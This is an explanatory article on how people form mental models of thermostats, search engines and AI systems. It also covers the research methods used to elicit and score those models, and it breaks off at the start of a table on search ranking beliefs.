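# Users' mental models of intelligent software and how to improve them

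## What is a user's mental model, and why does it matter for intelligent software?

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works. People use mental models to explain what a device or program has done, predict what it will do next and decide how to act. The idea comes from cognitive psychology. Researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, have applied it to calculators and word processors, and later to search engines, chatbots and recommender systems (programs that pick songs, films or products for a user).

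One of the clearest examples of a mental model involves the home thermostat rather than software. For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986), the anthropologist Willett Kempton interviewed Michigan residents about their heating and found two theories of how a thermostat works. According to the feedback theory, which heating engineers accept, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it at the chosen setting. The furnace runs at one speed, so a higher setting makes it run longer but doesn't make it produce heat faster. According to the valve theory, the thermostat works like a tap or a gas burner, and a higher setting makes heat come out faster.

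A well-educated man in his thirties, whom Kempton calls Bill, gave the fullest version of the valve theory. He compared the thermostat to a gas pedal, in that pushing the lever further makes the system put out more power. In a cold house, he might turn the dial up high to get a lot of warm air quickly, then turn it down. To keep the temperature steady, he looked for a setting that supplied heat as fast as the house lost it. He didn't always act on this theory, because turning the heat up high felt slightly sinful to him. Sometimes he set the dial where he wanted it and put up with the cold.

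Bill was not unusual. Of the 12 people in Kempton's detailed interviews, two held the valve theory in full and at least three more held part of it. In a Welsh study of 38 rural houses, 62% of residents said that turning the thermostat up full would warm a cold house faster. Among 43 college students in Massachusetts, between 24% and 46% would have turned the thermostat past the temperature they wanted, depending on which questions about similar situations they had just answered. This variation suggests that some of the students did not hold the belief very firmly. From this limited evidence, Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory.

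Someone who holds the feedback theory can set the thermostat and leave it, while someone who holds the valve theory has to keep adjusting it. Princeton researchers had recorded hourly thermostat settings in 26 identical New Jersey townhouses, and Kempton picked out two whose records fit these habits. In one, the setting changed mainly when people woke, went out or went to bed. In the other, somebody changed it almost every waking hour. But nobody had interviewed the people in those houses, and a couple who disagreed about the temperature could have produced the same frequent changes.

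In *Homeowner's Models of the Heating System and Heat Loss*, Kempton then combined interviews with instrument recordings in the same seven Michigan homes. One couple in their early sixties said they set the thermostat to 62°F when asleep or out and 70 or 72°F when at home, and the recordings confirmed it. The husband explained that the thermostat calls for the furnace to maintain the temperature. In the home of Jonelle, a nutritionist, the setting varied between 50 and 86°F with no daily cycle. She knew that the furnace came on when the house cooled, but she also spoke of a "high heat" that came out at higher settings, like the bigger flame in an oven. Kempton conceded that two households cannot prove cause, but in each one the recorded behaviour was consistent with the stated belief.

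The evidence that the false belief wastes energy is less clear than later summaries suggest. The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2002), in *Mental Models, Psychology of*, calls constant adjustment extremely expensive in fuel. But Kempton found no evidence of waste at Jonelle's house. After a rough correction for the weather, the house used more energy the following year, when a new head of household left the dial at a single, slightly higher setting. A steady dial also doesn't always mean that a resident holds the feedback theory. In the 47 English flats studied in *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial*, 24.5% of households barely touched the controls over a year, and some of those residents may never have put any theory to use.

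### The system, its image and the models of it

Discussions of mental models quickly get confused because several people can each have a picture of the same machine. In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman distinguished four things. The target system, t, is the machine itself, such as the thermostat with its furnace. A conceptual model, C(t), is an accurate, consistent and complete description that designers, teachers or scientists invent, such as a heating engineer's account. The mental model, M(t), is what the user actually has in mind, such as Bill's gas pedal. The fourth, C(M(t)), is a researcher's model of that mental model, such as Kempton's "valve theory", a written reconstruction of what Bill said that is probably tidier than his own thinking.

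The difference between the last two can cause mistakes. After the first interview with Jonelle, Kempton expected a regular daily thermostat setback and a simple feedback theory. He corrected both guesses only after using the recordings, reading the transcript more closely and holding a second interview.

Norman's 1986 chapter *Cognitive Engineering* added the system image, which is everything about the machine that a user can encounter, from knobs and displays to manuals and error messages. Designers build from their own conceptual model but cannot convey it to users directly, so users form a mental model by interpreting the system image. A thermostat's numbered dial looks much like a stove knob, and nothing on the front shows that it is a switch. Homes also contain far more valves than self-regulating devices, so the valve theory is a reasonable interpretation. Kempton reports that when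 people can see the heating system operate, they choose the feedback theory on their own.

Norman's observations of people using calculators, cameras and text editors suggested that mental models are often messy. People forgot details, confused similar devices and struggled to simulate in their heads what a device would do. Calculator users pressed the CLEAR button several times before each problem, even on machines that needed no clearing. Some admitted that such habits were superstitions. But the extra presses did no harm, and users didn't have to remember which calculators needed clearing.

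Psychologists of reasoning use the term "mental model" differently. Johnson-Laird (2010) holds that people reason by building a mental model of each distinct possibility that fits what they know, then drawing a conclusion from those models. Gentner calls these models temporary sketches in working memory, whereas a user's mental model of a machine is knowledge the user keeps from one occasion to the next.

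### Depth, truth and coverage

Users' mental models of the same system can differ in depth. In *Tell Me More?*, a study of a music recommender, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) distinguish functional from structural models. A functional model covers what a system does and how to use it, while a structural model covers how and why it works. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) give the example of a novice who believes that a computer remembers typed text only after someone presses "save". This functional model is enough to predict that switching the machine off before saving will lose the work. A structural model would add that unsaved text sits in memory that needs power, and that saving copies it to a disk. The added depth helps mostly when something breaks, since knowing how to use a computer does not help anyone repair one that will not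 start.

Soundness is how accurately a mental model describes the system, and completeness is how much of the system it covers. Kulesza and colleagues borrowed both terms from formal logic and explained them as "nothing but the truth" and "the whole truth". A tourist map that shows only the main streets, all in the right places, is sound but incomplete. A map that shows every alley but bends them to fit the page is complete but unsound.

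A user with a correct model of a device can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. One of Kempton's informants described a husband who held the correct feedback theory of the thermostat and concluded from it that turning the heat down at night saves no fuel, because the furnace must warm the whole house again. His reasoning left out heat loss, which falls as the house cools.

A folk theory is an informal, often shared belief about how something works, which people pick up from experience or from one another without technical instruction. Kempton contrasts folk theories with those that specialists learn from scientific literature and controlled experiments. For instance, many college students expect a ball on a string to keep curving after the spinner lets go. The ball flies off in a straight line, and Gentner notes that the error persists even after a few years of physics classes. Folk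 theories tend to cover a whole domain, such as motion, while a mental model usually concerns something more specific.

### Why a false model can work

Norman held that a mental model must be functional but need not be technically accurate, and in his experience it rarely is. The valve theory of thermostats, in which a higher setting makes the furnace run harder, is wrong but still useful. It correctly predicts that a lower setting burns less fuel, although the saving comes from reduced heat loss. It also implies that people should turn the heat up when the weather gets colder. The feedback theory implies that this is unnecessary, but in many houses draughts and uneven heating do make some rooms colder. Turning up the thermostat in a cold house doesn't make the furnace run harder, but a period of extra heat helps because walls, furniture and clothes warm up more slowly than the air, so a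 person who has just come in still feels cold when the air reaches its usual temperature. Kempton judged that the valve theory yields about as many useful predictions as the feedback theory, and that its main drawback is the bother of frequent adjustment.

A false mental model can still predict some things well, depending on which parts of it are wrong. Gentner describes a study of people's beliefs about electricity. People who used the analogy of water flowing through pipes were better at predicting what combinations of batteries would do, while those who used the analogy of a crowd moving through gates were better at predicting the effects of resistors.

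A user's mental model can be dangerously wrong about situations the user has not encountered. According to Gentner, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant took a high pressure reading to mean that the reactor held too much coolant, so they pumped large amounts of it out. In fact, the coolant had fallen so low that it was turning to steam, which drove the pressure up.

### What intelligent software adds

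A thermostat should be easy to understand because it has one dial and one function, its mechanism stays the same for years, and anyone in the room can feel the result.

Kulesza and colleagues define intelligent agents as programs whose behaviour is not fully determined until they have learned from the user's own data. The designers of a music recommender, for example, can describe exactly how it learns and still not know which song it will play next for a given listener. Their conceptual model of the program is therefore incomplete even before a user tries to form a mental model of it.

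Search engines were an early example of how confusing this can be. *Conceptual Models for Search Engines* (Hendry and Efthimiadis, 2008) reports that in January 2004, a Google search for "water" gave 97.8 million results, while "water OR skiing" gave 14.1 million and "skiing OR water" gave 13.9 million. Adding "OR skiing" should never reduce the count, and the order of the words should not matter. Hendry and Efthimiadis guessed that Google was estimating its counts probabilistically, but even an expert could not be sure, because search companies keep their algorithms secret. Google also recomputed its rankings from time to time, so a website could drop off the first page even if its owner had changed nothing.

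Chatbots make it even harder for users to form an accurate mental model. They run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to generate text. An LLM's answers don't follow written rules that a user could look up, and they can change with the wording of a question or with something said earlier in the conversation. An LLM may solve a problem that most people couldn't and then fail at one that looks trivial, so success on one task is a poor guide to the next. An update can also change its behaviour while the chat window looks the same. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, quotes the judgement that current models are "more complex and less interpretable than ever". It also lists predictability among the things that a machine needs if people are to work with it as a teammate.

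The interface does little to make up for this. Norman thought that a specialised tool such as a spreadsheet could present a clear model to its users, but that doing so was "perhaps undoable" for a general-purpose system with an almost unlimited range of users. A chatbot is an extreme case of such a system. Its system image is mostly an empty text box and the prose it returns, which can read just as smoothly when it is wrong. Its errors can therefore be harder to notice than broken heating in a cold house, and someone who copies an invented reference from its answer may never find out that it was invented.

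### Trust and reliance

Much of the interest in mental models of intelligent software comes from concern about whether people will use it at the right times. It helps to distinguish trust, which is an attitude towards a system, from reliance, which is acting on its output. For example, a lost driver may follow a navigation app despite distrusting it.

People who only vaguely understand a machine may rely on it less, even when it works properly. One woman in Norman's calculator study was unsure what the clear button cleared. She wrote her partial results on paper instead of storing them in the calculator's memory because she feared she would "mess up the memory".

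Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting its output when it is right. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the case at hand. To calibrate their trust, users need a mental model that can identify which cases the system gets wrong, because knowing its average accuracy is not enough. Someone who knows only that a chatbot answers nine questions in ten correctly has no reason to doubt one answer more than another, and will probably accept the wrong one along with the rest.

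## How can researchers find out what a user's mental model is?

A mental model exists only in a person's head, so researchers have to infer it from what the person says, draws, predicts or does. Elicitation is any procedure that gets a mental model into a form a researcher can study. *How to Answer Why* (Schrills and Franke, 2020) treats how to do this validly as a key question for research on AI and its users. Every method misses something, and two methods can give different pictures of the same person's understanding.

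### Asking people to talk, draw and explain

The most direct method is to interview users, as Kempton did about home heating. A general question such as "How does it work?" often gets a vague answer, so interviewers add what-if questions. UX Magazine's *Measuring Users Mental Models* describes a 1991 study of cash machines in which the psychologist Stephen Payne asked people to predict what the machine would do with various inputs.

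What-if questions can reveal differences in belief that ordinary use does not. Suppose one customer believes that a bank card stores the account balance, while another believes that the machine looks it up on a central computer. Both withdraw money in the same way. An interviewer could ask what would happen if a couple with two cards for one account emptied it with one card, then tried the other card at a different machine a minute later. The customer who thinks the balance is on the card should expect the second card to work. The interviewer learns both what the person believes and what they think follows from it. The main weakness is that the person may never have considered the matter. The results also depend heavily on the interviewer's skill, as *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) points out in a survey of elicitation methods.

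In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking as they use the system, and a moderator sometimes asks what they expect to happen next. The researcher hears expectations and surprises as they occur, but misses anything the participants do without thinking about it. Talking also takes mental effort. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021), a study of AI explanations, had only 6 of its 40 supervised participants think aloud, because the researchers worried that it would affect how people performed. Researchers can avoid this problem by interviewing people afterwards, perhaps while replaying a video of the session, but then they depend on the participants' memory.

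Some people find it easier to draw a system than to describe it. In a diagramming task, participants sketch the system's parts, label them and connect them with arrows. Hendry and Efthimiadis used this method for search engines. Researchers can translate each arrow into a statement, such as "the program collects pages and puts them in a list", and compare the statements with an expert's. A drawing shows which parts a person thinks the system has and how they think those parts connect, but it is less useful for showing what happens under different conditions. If a part is missing, the person may not know about it or may not have bothered to draw it.

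Researchers can also have the participant explain the system to someone else, a method known as teach-back. This produces a connected account in the participant's own words, in which gaps are hard to hide. But the method favours people who are good at explaining things. A quicker variant, ShadowBox Lite, starts from a ready-made explanation. The participant lists what is right and wrong with it, then compares that list with an expert's. This saves the researcher from analysing a long account, but the explanation supplies ideas that the participant might never have had otherwise.

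### Comprehension tests

A comprehension test uses questions with known right answers instead of open-ended ones. Kulesza and colleagues wrote six multiple-choice questions for their music recommender study. In each, participants had to pick which of four actions would best achieve a goal, such as getting a station to play more artists similar to the Beatles.

Because people can guess, the researchers also asked how many options each person could rule out before choosing. They used the answer as a measure of confidence from 1 to 4. With four options nobody can rule out more than three, so a 1 presumably means that the person ruled out none, and a 4 that only the chosen answer was left. Each question then counts as +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, multiplied by the confidence:

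score = sum over the six questions of (correctness × confidence)

The total runs from −24, for someone who is always sure and always wrong, to +24, for someone who is always sure and always right.

A hypothetical participant answers four questions correctly, with confidence ratings of 4, 3, 2 and 4, and two wrongly, with ratings of 3 and 1. The correct answers add 13 points and the wrong ones subtract 4, for a total of 9. If the participant had been fully confident in both wrong answers, the total would have been 5.

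The weighting separates people who don't know from people who are confidently wrong. Someone who can't rule out any answers will guess with confidence 1 every time. On average, they get 1.5 questions right and 4.5 wrong, and score −3. Someone who is certain of six wrong answers scores −24. Counting only correct answers would give these two people almost the same score, 1.5 and 0. Yet they would probably use the recommender very differently. The guesser might look for help, while the confident person might keep giving feedback that makes the station worse.

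But a single total can hide differences too. A cautious participant who gets five questions right with confidence 2 and one wrong with confidence 1 also scores 9, but knew more of the answers than the invented participant above. Kulesza and colleagues checked for this problem by comparing their two groups again without the confidence weights, and the results were nearly identical. A comprehension test also covers only what its writers thought to ask about. These six questions are about which action to take, so a person with a good functional model could answer them all without knowing how the recommender works inside.

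### Prediction tasks and usage logs

In a prediction task, the participant looks at a case and says what the system will do with it. The researcher compares the answer with what the system does. Making such predictions is close to what users need a mental model for in practice, but the scores are easy to misread.

Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, showed 149 people 60 pictures in three blocks of 20. Participants predicted whether an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, would label each picture as being about baseball, and they learned its decision after each prediction. The classifier labeled 14 of the 20 pictures in each block correctly, so someone who assumed it was always right would have scored 14 per block without understanding anything about it.

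People who saw only the picture they were asked about averaged 12.0, 13.4 and 12.8 correct predictions in the three blocks. These averages are above the 10 expected from coin flips but below the score from a simple rule, which is to assume that the classifier never makes mistakes. Another group also saw, in the last two blocks, four pictures that the classifier treated as similar. They averaged 14.3 in the final block, barely more than the rule would have scored. A prediction score therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the score from such a rule.

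A person can also predict correctly for the wrong reason. Hoffman and colleagues recommend collecting a confidence rating and a written justification with each prediction. Glasgow and colleagues did both and received about 8,000 comments. One participant wrote that they had started by looking for bats and gloves, but came to think that the field and the players' uniforms mattered more. Counting correct predictions would not have revealed that change. However, people commented on only 59% of the pictures on average. They commented more often when they expected the classifier to disagree with them, so the comments overrepresent the cases that people found odd.

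Researchers can collect usage logs without asking people any questions. The music recommender in the study by Kulesza and colleagues automatically recorded how long people spent adjusting it, which controls they used and how often. Logs can cover days of normal use without a researcher interrupting, but they don't show people's reasons, and neither did the New Jersey thermostat records. A listener who skips a song may believe that skipping teaches the program something, or may just dislike the song. Logs are more useful for checking what people say in interviews, as Kempton did in the Michigan homes.

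### Turning open answers into scores

Researchers have to turn interviews, drawings and written explanations into something they can count before they can compare many people. They do this by coding, which means marking each place where an answer expresses a particular idea. To judge how accurate a mental model is, they take the ideas to look for from a reference model, usually the conceptual model of the people who built the system.

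Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, used this approach with 124 people who had no training in AI. The participants watched an AI-controlled tank make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. Before each decision, they clicked on the object they expected it to attack and said why. At the end, they described the agent's method in their own words. These descriptions were scored on four basic concepts the designers had in mind: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers targets that are large and healthy. Each concept was worth 25% of the participant's score, and the last was split equally between "large" and "healthy". Someone who wrote only that the tank attacks big enemies to get the most points would earn 62.5% (25 + 25 + 12.5). Subtler observations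 could earn a little extra credit.

Researchers can code a user's explanation for soundness and completeness separately. Hoffman and colleagues break an expert's explanation of a car's cruise control into six propositions, such as that the control unit calculates the car's speed. Suppose a user makes four claims about cruise control, and three of them match the expert's. The user's model is 50% complete because it covers three of the six propositions. If the fourth claim is false, and not something true that the expert left out, the model is 75% sound, since three of its four claims are correct.

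Two people can read the same vague answer differently, so researchers usually have two coders work independently on a sample and compare the results. In the tank study, two researchers coded 20% of the answers, reached 90.2% agreement, and then one of them coded the rest. But simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is, because coders will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

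kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two coders look for one idea in 100 answers and agree on 90 of them. If each coder found the idea in half of the answers, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. If each found it in 90 answers, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to about 0.44. Anderson and colleagues report a percentage instead of kappa, so readers can't tell how much of the agreement was due to chance. One of their two coders had helped design the agent. A designer knows the right answers but may be quick to see them in an unclear description.

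### Questions that create the answer

People who have never wondered how a chatbot produces its answers will usually still give an explanation if a researcher asks. They may have formed that "mental model" only when asked. The Massachusetts students, whose answers about thermostats shifted, may have done the same.

Mueller and colleagues warn that experiments tacitly make participants explain the system to themselves, which improves their understanding. Participants in the tank study described the agent after giving written reasons for 14 predictions, so their descriptions may reflect what people can work out in a two-hour session more than what an ordinary player would believe. Researchers can reduce this effect by asking open questions before specific ones and by varying the order of tasks between participants.

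### Knowing without being able to say

In their textbook, Preece, Rogers and Sharp ask how anyone can know that what people say reflects the knowledge they actually use with a device. They give the example of early cash machines, some of which handed out the money before returning the card. Surprisingly many customers walked away without the card. Most of them could presumably have told an interviewer that the machine gives the card back, but that knowledge did not affect what they did once they had their money.

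People can also perform well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of a system, as they did with a simulated industrial process in a 1984 study by Berry and Broadbent that Hoffman and colleagues cite. Hoffman and colleagues also cite work by St-Cyr and Burns in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were not better at predicting what it would do. In the tank study, only the participants who saw both types of explanation described the agent significantly better than those who saw none, yet in some situations they predicted its next move worse than everyone else.

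### Why people overrate their understanding

Asking people how well they understand a system would be much easier, but they tend to overestimate their understanding. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called this the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, their participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings were lower. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta).

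People's ratings of their own understanding may be misleading partly because of how the question is worded. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone, not how short-range radio waves carry sound. A person who can use a device may therefore give a high rating for understanding "how it works", reporting the quality of their functional model when the researcher wants to know about their structural one. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also feel they know something if they could get it from a search engine or an AI.

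Chromik and colleagues tested whether the illusion also affects people who receive explanations from AI. They asked participants to imagine lending money through an online platform. A spreadsheet showed 16 loan requests, each with a model's prediction of how likely the borrower was to miss a payment. Red and blue shading showed how much each fact about the borrower raised or lowered the predicted risk. Forty people took part over video calls with a moderator, and 107 did the study online without one. Participants explored the spreadsheet, wrote an explanation of how the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw how they had done. After each step, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

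The online participants rated themselves 4.33 on average before they had seen any explanation of the model. Their average rose to 4.75 after they explored the shaded spreadsheet and fell to 3.64 by the end. In the moderated study, the average fell from 4.60 to 3.73. 63% of the moderated participants and 72% of the online ones finished with a lower rating than they had given after exploring. They had reason to lower it, because they answered an average of 2.85 and 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, while random guessing would have given 1.86.

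The two groups lost confidence at different points. Writing an explanation significantly lowered ratings in the moderated study, where people spent about 11 minutes on it. It made no significant difference in the online study, where people spent about 7 minutes. Their ratings fell only when they saw their test results. An online survey that asks for a quick explanation may therefore fail to expose the illusion.

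However, people's ratings of their own understanding can fall for reasons other than how little they know. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments, with 240, 327 and 264 participants, in which trying to explain one thing, such as a zip, also made people report knowing less about unrelated things, such as how snow forms. Failing to explain something may shake people's confidence in general. The paper also notes that people often give lower ratings the second time even without doing anything in between, so two of the experiments included a group that explained nothing. The loan study had no such group, so some of its decline in ratings may come from repeated rating, but its low prediction scores don't have this problem.

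People's ratings of their own understanding can also rise when their understanding doesn't. In the music recommender study by Kulesza and colleagues, people who had received only basic instructions rated their understanding at 4.5 out of 7 on the first day and 5.25 on the fifth, but their comprehension scores did not change significantly.

### Measures for AI that explains itself

Hoffman and colleagues developed their proposals for explainable AI, meaning systems that give users reasons for their outputs. The updated version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), covers six things: the quality of an explanation, users' satisfaction with it, their mental models, their curiosity, whether their trust and reliance are appropriate, and how well the person and the AI perform together. Measuring these separately prevents researchers from assuming that a satisfied user understands the system.

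Independent researchers judge an explanation's quality with a checklist. Users rate their own satisfaction by responding to statements such as "I understand this explanation of how the software works". Hoffman and colleagues tested the satisfaction scale on eight volunteers, who gave an average score of 42.75 to good explanations and 30.00 to deliberately bad ones. The difference was large but narrowly missed statistical significance. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors, so the test doesn't show whether users would give a low score to a well-written but false explanation. On a separate checklist, users indicate why they wanted an explanation. One possible answer is that the AI surprised them, which is useful because it means they had expected something else.

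These methods need some changes for chatbots. The loan model gives one prediction for each application, but a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so one response isn't enough to tell whether a participant predicted correctly. A researcher could ask the chatbot each question many times and ask participants how often they expect a correct answer. The researcher should also record the exact version of the chatbot.

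### Choosing a method

To find out what people believe in their own terms, researchers should start with open interviews or drawings, before any multiple-choice question suggests an answer. To measure whether a lesson made people's mental models more accurate, they need to give a comprehension test, or code people's explanations against a reference model, both before and after the lesson. A prediction task is better for testing whether users can tell when a system will fail, as long as it includes enough failures to expose people who assume the system is always right. Logs combined with interviews can show whether people act on what they say they believe. Self-ratings measure how well people think they understand the system, and are much more informative alongside a test score, because the gap between the two shows overconfidence.

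Hoffman and colleagues advise using more than one method, though not necessarily with every participant. They suggest studying the mental models of a representative group of 10 to 12 people. If those with better models also perform better with the system, later studies can measure performance alone. This check matters because Berry and Broadbent's operators performed well despite a poor understanding.

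## What do people think search engines do?

Search engine users type a few words and get a list of pages, but they see almost nothing of how the search engine produces it. *Search Engine Users*, an early report on American habits, describes people as very happy with search engines but "strikingly unaware" of how they work. Knowing how a search engine produces its list helps us recognise the mistakes people make about it.

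### From web page to results page

*How Web Search Engines Work* (Davis, 2013) divides a search engine into three programs. The crawler collects pages from the web and stores copies of them. The indexer uses the copies to build an index, which lists the pages on which each word appears, like the index of a book. The query engine takes the user's words, looks them up in the index and produces the results page.

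Suppose someone searches for "boat fire". The index lists pages 2, 5 and 9 under "boat" and pages 5, 7 and 9 under "fire". An engine that requires both words finds pages 5 and 9, while an engine that accepts either word finds 2, 5, 7 and 9. Both engines search the index rather than reading the live web while the user waits, so a page the crawler has never visited can't appear in the results, however well it fits the search.

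The engine then ranks the pages it has found by combining many signals, including where the search words appear on a page and which other pages link to it. Hendry and Efthimiadis describe a prank in which about twenty bloggers linked the phrase "miserable failure" to President George W. Bush's official biography. The links made the biography the top result for that phrase, although the words appeared nowhere on the page. Advertisers can buy space on the results page, but on Google, buying an ad does not move a site up among the ordinary results.

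### Library catalogues and early search engines

Researchers studied these beliefs before the web existed. In *The user's mental model of an information retrieval system*, Borgman (1985) had Stanford undergraduates with little computing experience learn a computerised library catalogue, which required them to combine search terms with operators such as AND and OR. Of the 43 students, 11 couldn't complete 14 simple searches in half an hour, even though nine of the searches repeated examples from the instructions.

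Borgman analysed how 28 of the students who passed this test described the system. Fifteen gave some kind of abstract description, four compared it to a card catalogue, and one imagined robots fetching sheets of paper from bins. The other eight could not describe it in terms of any model. Fourteen of the 28 had read instructions that explained the system as a card catalogue, but only three of them described it that way.

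Borgman found no relationship between how well students described the catalogue and how well they used it. Students could often explain how they had searched, including what the system did at each step, but then could not describe the same operations when Borgman asked how the system worked. The interviews may therefore have measured students' ability to describe a mental model more than whether they had one.

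The operators themselves were an obstacle, though. Hendry and Efthimiadis report a 1990 study by Greene and colleagues that used similar searches, in which the weakest participants wrote about 10% of their AND/OR expressions correctly and the strongest about 90%. When people could instead pick out examples of what they wanted, everyone reached about 90%. Changing the interface therefore helped the weaker participants without requiring them to understand the operators better.

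Web search engines mostly did away with the operators, but each engine still applied its own hidden rules to the words people typed. Muramatsu and Pratt (2001), in *Transparent Queries*, asked 14 people to explain results that depended on these rules. In one case, a search for "to be or not to be" returned nothing because the engine ignored very common words, known as stop words, and the phrase contains no others. Most participants couldn't explain this. Hendry and Efthimiadis report that only two of the 14 could, even approximately, while Hearst (2009), in *The Design of Search User Interfaces*, says that two thirds couldn't, which would leave four or five who could.

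Hearst also reports that participants in the same study compared engines that required every search word with engines that accepted any of them. Most could not explain why the results differed, and some assumed that the stricter engine had a smaller collection of pages. That is a reasonable guess from a shorter list of results, but it could lead someone to switch engines when deleting a search word would have been enough. Two thirds of participants also did not expect "boat fire" and "fire boat" to give different results, although word order affected results on some engines of the time.

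Most of these participants were students or other volunteers, who probably know more about computers than the average person. Hearst describes a 2004 study by Hargittai that avoided this problem with a random sample of 100 people from a New Jersey county. Many of them confused the search box with the browser's address bar. Some typed queries without spaces, such as "fordescort", as they would in a web address. Hearst also cites a 1997 study in which some beginners concluded from one failed search that the system had nothing on their subject, or that they were incapable of searching.

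### What 232 students drew

Hendry and Efthimiadis ran a much larger study in 2003. Students at the University of Washington had about ten minutes at the start of a class to draw and label a sketch of how a search engine works. Hendry and Efthimiadis report 232 sketches in the chapter's method section and in an earlier paper on the same study, but 200 students in the chapter's summary. The students were 53 first-year undergraduates, 95 informatics undergraduates and 84 graduate students, mostly in library and information science or information management.

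The researchers compared each sketch with a reference model of 14 components, divided into three phases.

| Phase | Components in the reference model | Among the four most often drawn | Among the four least often drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indexing | Web content, crawling, extracting words, building the index, analysing links, storage | Web content | Analysing links |
| Searching | User, user's need, query, results | User, query, results | User's need |
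| Matching | Processing the query, matching words, looking words up in the index, ranking | None | Processing the query, looking words up in the index |

Four coders checked every sketch for every component, making 12,992 judgements. Any two coders agreed about 84% of the time, but much of that agreement could be chance because most components were missing from most sketches. The average kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.57. The researchers therefore counted a component as present only if at least three of the four coders saw it.

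The average sketch contained 4.5 of the 14 components. The median was 1 for first-year students, 4 for informatics students and 6 for graduate students. Some sketches contained none. One student wrote only "Magic", and another sketch showed an octopus. The chapter gives the number of sketches with no components as 25 in the text and 17 in a caption.

Students mostly drew the parts they could see. They knew that a person types a query and gets results that lead to web pages, but few showed what the engine does with the query or how it uses links. Most sketches therefore show a functional model and little of a structural one.

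Hendry and Efthimiadis accept that a quick drawing of a complex system probably underestimates what students know. For example, the user's need was among the components students drew least often, though surely they all knew that people search because they want something. There is also reason for some caution in comparing the groups, because instructions and time varied from class to class. Even so, a median of 6 out of 14 is low for graduate students in a field that teaches people how to find information.

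The scores measure completeness rather than soundness, so a sketch could earn points for its components even if it connected them wrongly. Hendry and Efthimiadis list the errors separately but don't say how many students made each one. Some students drew the web as an organised collection or assumed that a full list of websites existed somewhere. No such list exists, so a search engine needs a crawler to find pages. Others put Google at the centre of the web, with direct connections to every site. A high-school student in a 1999 study by Fidel and colleagues, which the chapter also cites, similarly pictured "a master program or something" into which everyone puts information, which would make a crawler unnecessary.

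Other sketches were partly right. Some showed web pages on bookshelves inside the search engine, or results prepared before anyone searched for them. An engine does store copies of pages and build its index in advance, but it generally has to select and rank pages when a query arrives. Students also often drew the engine comparing the query with pages letter by letter. This would find the right pages, but it would be far too slow for billions of them, so engines use an index instead.

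A few of the errors involved who decides what appears. Some students thought people used editorial or legal standards to choose which pages to index. Students also often named meta tags, labels a site's owner can attach to a page, as a source for the index. Engines treat these labels very cautiously because owners have a reason to exaggerate. A shopkeeper who thinks meta tags determine the ranking could spend a weekend perfecting them and see no change.

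Misunderstanding the index can cost money in other ways too. Hendry and Efthimiadis retell a newspaper story about a woman who wanted to sell a pair of earrings on eBay and checked the spelling "chandaleer" on Google. She found 85 results and assumed the spelling was correct, but "chandelier" would have given her 715,000. An index records words as people write them, including their mistakes, so finding a word there is weak evidence that it is spelled correctly.

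### A person at the other end

Some people believe that a human does the searching. Kodama, St. Jean and colleagues (2016) asked 26 middle-school students in an after-school programme to draw how they thought Google worked. One of the ideas that came up gave the paper its title, *There's a creepy guy on the other end at Google*. In the journal version, Kodama and colleagues argue that children who understood Google better would write better queries and judge the results better. The drawings can't test this, because they show what children believe and not how well they search.

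Some adults also have this idea. Zhang (2008), in *Undergraduate Students' Mental Models of the Web as an Information Retrieval System*, interviewed 44 students at the University of North Carolina and had them draw the web. Three thought that a person carried out their searches. One described people with nothing else to do who sit at home and type the words into a little box. These students had used the web for about eight years on average and searched it about seven times a day, but this experience had not corrected the belief.

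Drawings alone would be weaker evidence for this belief. Many of the Washington students drew computers with arms and smiling faces, or gnomes and robots at work inside the engine. Hendry and Efthimiadis treat these as metaphors, since someone who draws a gnome probably doesn't believe in it. Zhang's students gave their explanation in an interview, so they are more likely to have meant it literally. However, three people out of 44 are too few to show how common the belief is.

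Keyword matching was the most common explanation in Zhang's interviews. About 41% of the students said explicitly that a search engine looks for pages containing the words they typed. Only two went further and described crawlers that collect and catalogue pages before anyone searches. One other student said that Google had "already presearched everything". No engine covers everything, but most of the work does happen in advance, which the keyword-matching explanation leaves out.

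Zhang also asked how information on the web is organised. Fifteen students said by subject, which resembles the organised collection in some of the Washington sketches. Seven said by what you are looking for, which fairly describes a results page, but the search engine creates that order for each search and the web itself is not arranged that way.

### How people think results get their order

Zhang's students had plenty of ideas about ranking, and some of them named more than one factor.

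| What puts a page near the top | Students who mentioned it |
|---|---|
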